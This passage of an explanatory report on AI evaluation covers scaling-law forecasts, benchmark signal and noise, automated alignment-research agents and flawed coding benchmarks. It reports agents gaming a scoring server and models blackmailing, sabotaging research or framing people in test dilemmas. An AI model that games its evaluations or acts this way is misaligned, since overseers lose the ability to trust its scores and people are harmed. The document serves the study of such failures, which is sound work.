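| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
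| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Surprisingly, the general loss had the lower average error. Task loss did better for both models on MMLU, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, but much worse on the two ARC tests. On those tests, the scaling law overestimated the large models' task loss by 7% to 16%, so the accuracy forecasts were too low. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as a general rule, because MMLU and HellaSwag have by far the most questions and so the least noisy results, and because loss on web text may not track tasks from other domains. Both reasons are sensible, but a developer with a new task would do well to try both losses.

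An error in predicted loss doesn't always lead to a large error in predicted accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the predictions of task loss were off by 12% and 19%, but the accuracy forecasts missed by only about 3 points, partly because accuracy on that test changes slowly with loss. Predicting loss first is still useful. When the team predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, the average error was over 30 points.

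These forecasts are for a test format in which the model scores each option separately. Often, the prompt instead lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters score close to chance in that format, so the 16 small models were no help. The team had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter run and the first quarter of the 13-billion one. These let them forecast MMLU accuracy to within 0.4 points, but a forecast is less useful when so much of the training is already done. *Hinted Scaling Laws* uses graded hints, a newer way to get information from models that still score at chance.

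### Choosing training data with small models

Developers can't safely rank training datasets by general loss, because equal loss means equal skill only when the data stays the same. Instead, they commonly train a small model on each dataset and pick the dataset whose model scores best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used the largest models to determine which dataset was better in each of the 300 possible pairs.

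The scores of the 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset for a billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs. The example with five models had the same ranking accuracy, and here too the errors could include a serious mistake about which dataset is best. Some of the errors may come from random variation in the billion-parameter models' scores. When the team retrained these models with different random seeds, accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. The team defined the better dataset by the average of three seeds, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

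The team fitted eight scaling-law variants to the small models, most of them two-step forecasts like those above, but none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. In principle, a scaling law can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't do. Errors in the fitted curves apparently offset that advantage.

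The compute that small models needed to predict the winner varied widely by benchmark. They needed far less on MMLU and the ARC tests than on HellaSwag. On BoolQ, their predictions were hardly better than guessing until they had nearly as much compute as the target.

Magnusson and colleagues improved the predictions when they ranked small models by the average probability they gave to correct answers, a measure closely related to task loss. Ranking accuracy then exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the target's compute. The gain was largest in programming, where small models solve too few problems to be ranked reliably by accuracy.

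This measure didn't help with two mathematics tests, where the team could predict which dataset would lead a large model to give right answers more probability, but not which would lead it to solve more problems. The measure's advantage also faded as the small models grew. Once they had more than about a tenth of the target's compute, their accuracy tended to be the better guide, probably because accuracy takes the wrong options into account.

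A target model with a billion parameters is small, and going from 150 million to a billion takes only about 40 times as much compute in this setup. Developers usually extrapolate much further, so the 80% figure may be too high for them. Newer proxies, such as the one in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, combine several measurements and rank models much better than general loss does.

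### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

Why do some benchmarks support better decisions than others? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compare how far apart a benchmark places different models with how much one model's score fluctuates:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\,/\,\text{mean score of the models}}{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}\,/\,\text{their mean score}}$$

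For models A to E, the signal is (44 − 33)/39.8 = 0.28. Suppose the last five checkpoints of one run score 42, 44, 41, 43 and 45. Their mean is 43 and their standard deviation is 1.6, so the noise is 0.037 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 7.5. For the three best models, A, B and C, the signal is only 0.07 and the ratio is 1.9, so the benchmark is much less useful for choosing among them.

Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio on the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*. Across benchmarks, its correlation with ranking accuracy was 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. HellaSwag scores were steady but close together. ARC-Challenge separated the models more clearly, but the scores of billion-parameter models varied over a 1.7-point range during the last 30 checkpoints. The ratio explains about 63% of the variation in ranking accuracy, so it is a good first filter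 but not a substitute for checking the ranking itself.

Measuring the noise from saved checkpoints takes little compute. To test whether this shortcut was reliable, the team trained 20 additional billion-parameter models, changing the random starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs.

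Noisier scores also tend to be harder to forecast. Across 30 tasks, the noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's score had a correlation of 0.65 with the error in predicting that score. This is stronger evidence than an earlier result from Bhagia and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.82 between the noise in a small model's task loss and the error in converting loss to accuracy. They had only ten tasks, and without one very noisy task, WinoGrande, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

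A developer can often improve a benchmark without writing new questions. Heineman and colleagues got more reliable decisions by averaging scores over several checkpoints, measuring the probability of right answers instead of accuracy, and dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Some of the reduced benchmarks had fewer than half the original questions and worked better than the full versions.

A high ratio means that a benchmark separates models consistently, but it might separate them by something the developer doesn't care about. For example, a test that rewarded long answers could have a high ratio. The signal also depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one unusually bad model can inflate it.

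### Predicting gains from an earlier training run

Before post-training a model, a developer may want to know which problems it will learn to solve, for example to decide which ones to train on. In October 2026, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* measured how much better an existing post-trained checkpoint predicts this than other signals do, using two base models with 1.5 billion parameters. The test problems came from mathematics competitions, and the base models solved them in fewer than one try in ten. For each of 18 post-training runs, the study correlated the gain on each problem with several predictors:

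| Predictor | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of one existing post-trained checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The existing checkpoint beat the best base-model signal in 17 of the 18 runs, but part of its lead is artificial. A run's gain is the success rate after training minus the base model's success rate, and both gains are calculated with the same estimate of the base model's rate. If the base model truly solves a problem 10% of the time but happened to solve it in 6% of its tries, both gains come out four points too high and seem to agree. With separate estimates for the two runs, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, against 0.28 and 0.16 for the best base-model signal. The checkpoint still led on both models, but by less on the DeepSeek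 model.

The base-model signals included the average log-probability per token of a correct solution, which is essentially a task loss. Its correlation with the average gain over all runs was only 0.26 for one base model and 0.18 for the other. The gains were consistent enough across independent runs that a perfect predictor of what the runs share could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with their average gain. A model's final accuracy on each problem was easier to predict than its gain, because accuracy after training depends heavily on what the model could already do.

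The existing checkpoint has to come from the same base model. Gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25, even on problems that both could sometimes solve. The study also covered only small models and competition mathematics, so the advantage of existing checkpoints may differ elsewhere.

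## Whether an improvement carries over to new data and real use

A benchmark that ranks models reliably can stop doing so once people use it to choose among methods. A developer tries a method and keeps it if the score goes up. After many rounds, some of the methods will have been kept only because they suit that particular benchmark.

Some improvements are due to luck. Suppose a developer tries 100 methods that all have a true accuracy of 60% and make their mistakes independently. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the best of the 100 will typically score about 65.5%. If the weak supervisor is also right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%, the best method appears to have recovered 55% of the gap (a PGR of 0.55), although no method is any better than the supervisor. On 500 new questions, the same method would score about 60%.

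Testing a method on new questions from the same source is enough to show whether its improvement was luck. But the method may also exploit a consistent feature of the data, just as a chatbot in training can exploit a reward model's tendency to score long answers higher. The new questions will share that feature, so the developer also needs to test on a different dataset. If the method is meant for larger models or another kind of work, the developer has to test it there as well. The developer can't use any of these tests while searching for the method, because a test checked after every round becomes one more thing to optimize.

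### AI agents that do weak-to-strong research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic released in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong student on labels from a weaker supervisor. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues' students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The test combined held-out examples from the two training datasets with examples from two other benchmarks.

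Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, such as training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the same problem. Each proposed its own ideas, wrote code and trained models, and they shared their findings and code. They couldn't see the true labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as they liked. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

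Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, but still reached almost three times the human result.

The comparison with people is lopsided because the two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The 0.97 score is also probably too high, because the agents chose their methods using scores from the same test. The team acknowledges that unlimited scoring essentially turned its test set into a validation set. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. Such methods could do well even on the out-of-distribution questions, so the team recommends testing on entirely new datasets.

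### The agents' methods on other tasks

The team applied two of the methods that the agents had found on the chat data to two other tasks, judging whether math solutions and programs were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The code score was half the math score but still about double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate on code.

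A third test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method tried there had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat test. (Anthropic's shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method, but by the full report's figures it wasn't.) It corrects the weak labels with the help of the untrained student, in four steps:

1. Ask the student which of two responses, A or B, is better, and record the probability it gives to each. Repeat this with several prompts and with the responses in both orders.
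2. Estimate how often the weak labels are wrong, allowing the error rate to vary with signs such as the supervisor's confidence.
3. Combine the weak label with the student's preference to get a new probability that A is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its improved predictions to correct the labels again.

Suppose the weak label is B, labels like it are right 60% of the time, and the student gives A a probability of 70%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

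$$\frac{0.7\times 0.4}{0.7\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.6}\approx 0.61$$

so the method now favors A. If the student had given A only 55%, the result would be 0.45, and the label would stay B. Something like this happened at production scale. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the final improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out the model's knowledge. They had it answer with a single token, and it might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned first. They also tried only one method. More generally, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data, and work elsewhere only if those features are present. Size alone could make a difference. For instance, methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models in the study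 but might succeed on larger ones.

Anthropic still considers the result real progress. The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and Anthropic argues that trying many ideas cheaply could make up for poor judgment about which ones are promising. People could then spend more time designing evaluations. A weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects might also help train agents to judge research that can't be measured by a single score. Anthropic concedes that this problem was unusually well suited to automation because it has such a score.

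The math result supports this case best, because luck on the chat test can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on different data. The production trial shows that a large gain on two small models may still be of no use to a developer. So far, the study is stronger evidence that agents can speed up the search for methods than that they have found one ready for use.

### Keeping one test out of the search

A follow-up study separated the search from the final test more carefully. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small public models to correct ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time. Examples are deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, the evaluations had separate roles:

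| Evaluation | Use |
|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The agents saw the scores and tried to raise them |
| One hidden benchmark | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehavior | The researchers used it only to test the chosen method |

The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement they achieved on each public benchmark. A method that achieves 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method can't score well by exploiting only one or two benchmarks. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

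With several benchmarks, the improvements carried over. On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Under Petri, the chosen methods reduced misbehavior for almost every problem and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones used in the search. On deception, the best method achieved 82% of the possible improvement on the public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that such figures are biased upward because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The Petri results don't have this bias, since nobody used them to choose a method.

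That advantage disappeared in a further experiment that was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. This time, though, the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so an equally good result on a different audit would be more convincing. The study also didn't test whether these improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

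### Training on cases like the test

People can wear out a test just as agents can, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how this happened at Anthropic. The test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The team tried to lower the rate with several sets of training examples:

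| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

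The last two rows are equally good on this test. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training examples looked much less like the test. Because it had not been trained on the test's dilemmas, its low score on the test was also better evidence of how it would behave in other new situations. Training on test-like cases is risky because it can lower the test score without fixing the underlying problem, and the developer can then no longer rely on the test to detect that problem.

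Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example of an improvement that carried over poorly to new situations. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas resembling those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training data, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is consistent with poor carryover but does not prove it.

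The advice data differed from the test, but it worked only after the team had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their audits cover a finite set of problems, so a good result can't rule out misbehavior that nobody thought to test for.

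### What a coding benchmark stopped measuring

Programmers can check directly whether a model's skill is useful by reading its code and deciding whether to accept it. Developers long relied on an easier substitute, a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from public Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the project's code. Automated tests then check whether the change works without breaking anything else.

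OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

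The other reason was that the models' training data had included some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems, presumably because the projects are public and AI developers train models on them.

These flaws make a high score hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A very good programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, and further gains could easily come from models remembering what the hidden tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company thought nearly impossible.

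OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass, so flawed tests can make a model look better than it is as well as worse.

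### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's *maintainers*, who decide which proposed changes to merge into the code, may reject even a correct program if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

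The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect a reviewer's taste or strictness. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after the adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests (35 points without the adjustment), and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

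The 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. Still, the difference is too large for noise to explain. Some changes were rejected for style, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke other code. METR also found signs that the acceptance rate was improving more slowly than test scores, though that result depends on which models METR includes.

The study doesn't show that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, and newer models may do better. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the models' changes to pass.

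### Grading code by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' judgment into a benchmark called FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Experienced developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending more than 40 hours on each, and list the criteria that a good solution must meet. Some criteria are *blockers*, which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets.

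Several kinds of check go beyond ordinary tests:

- The model's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there can't detect the problem.
- The change must stay within limits on its size and on which files it touches.
- A language model reviews the code for readability and for how well it follows the project's conventions.
- Where solutions can vary, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording that the solution uses, so that a valid solution doesn't fail over details.

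One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was exactly right, so the solution would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The solution failed because the maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

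Task authors look for loopholes by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution. They also write a valid alternative to their own solution to make sure the criteria accept it. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related piece of code, for example, the model should fix both. Scores fell for all eight models that Cognition compared:

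| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

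The two versions rank 24 of the 28 pairs of models the same way, but the newer one separates the models much more clearly, with 28 points between the best and worst instead of 11.

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, dropped from third place to sixth, but the scores don't indicate that the company had tuned it to the older version. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the older version and leads it by 6.2 on the newer one, so the benefit of that training carried over. SWE-2 probably dropped in rank because of weaknesses it shares with Kimi K3.

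FrontierCode is still a proxy. A language model judges part of each solution, and a developer who trained against those judgments could learn to exploit them. Nobody has shown that a higher score leads to more merged changes in ordinary work, where reviewers comment and contributors revise. METR suggests measuring that process directly by comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change.
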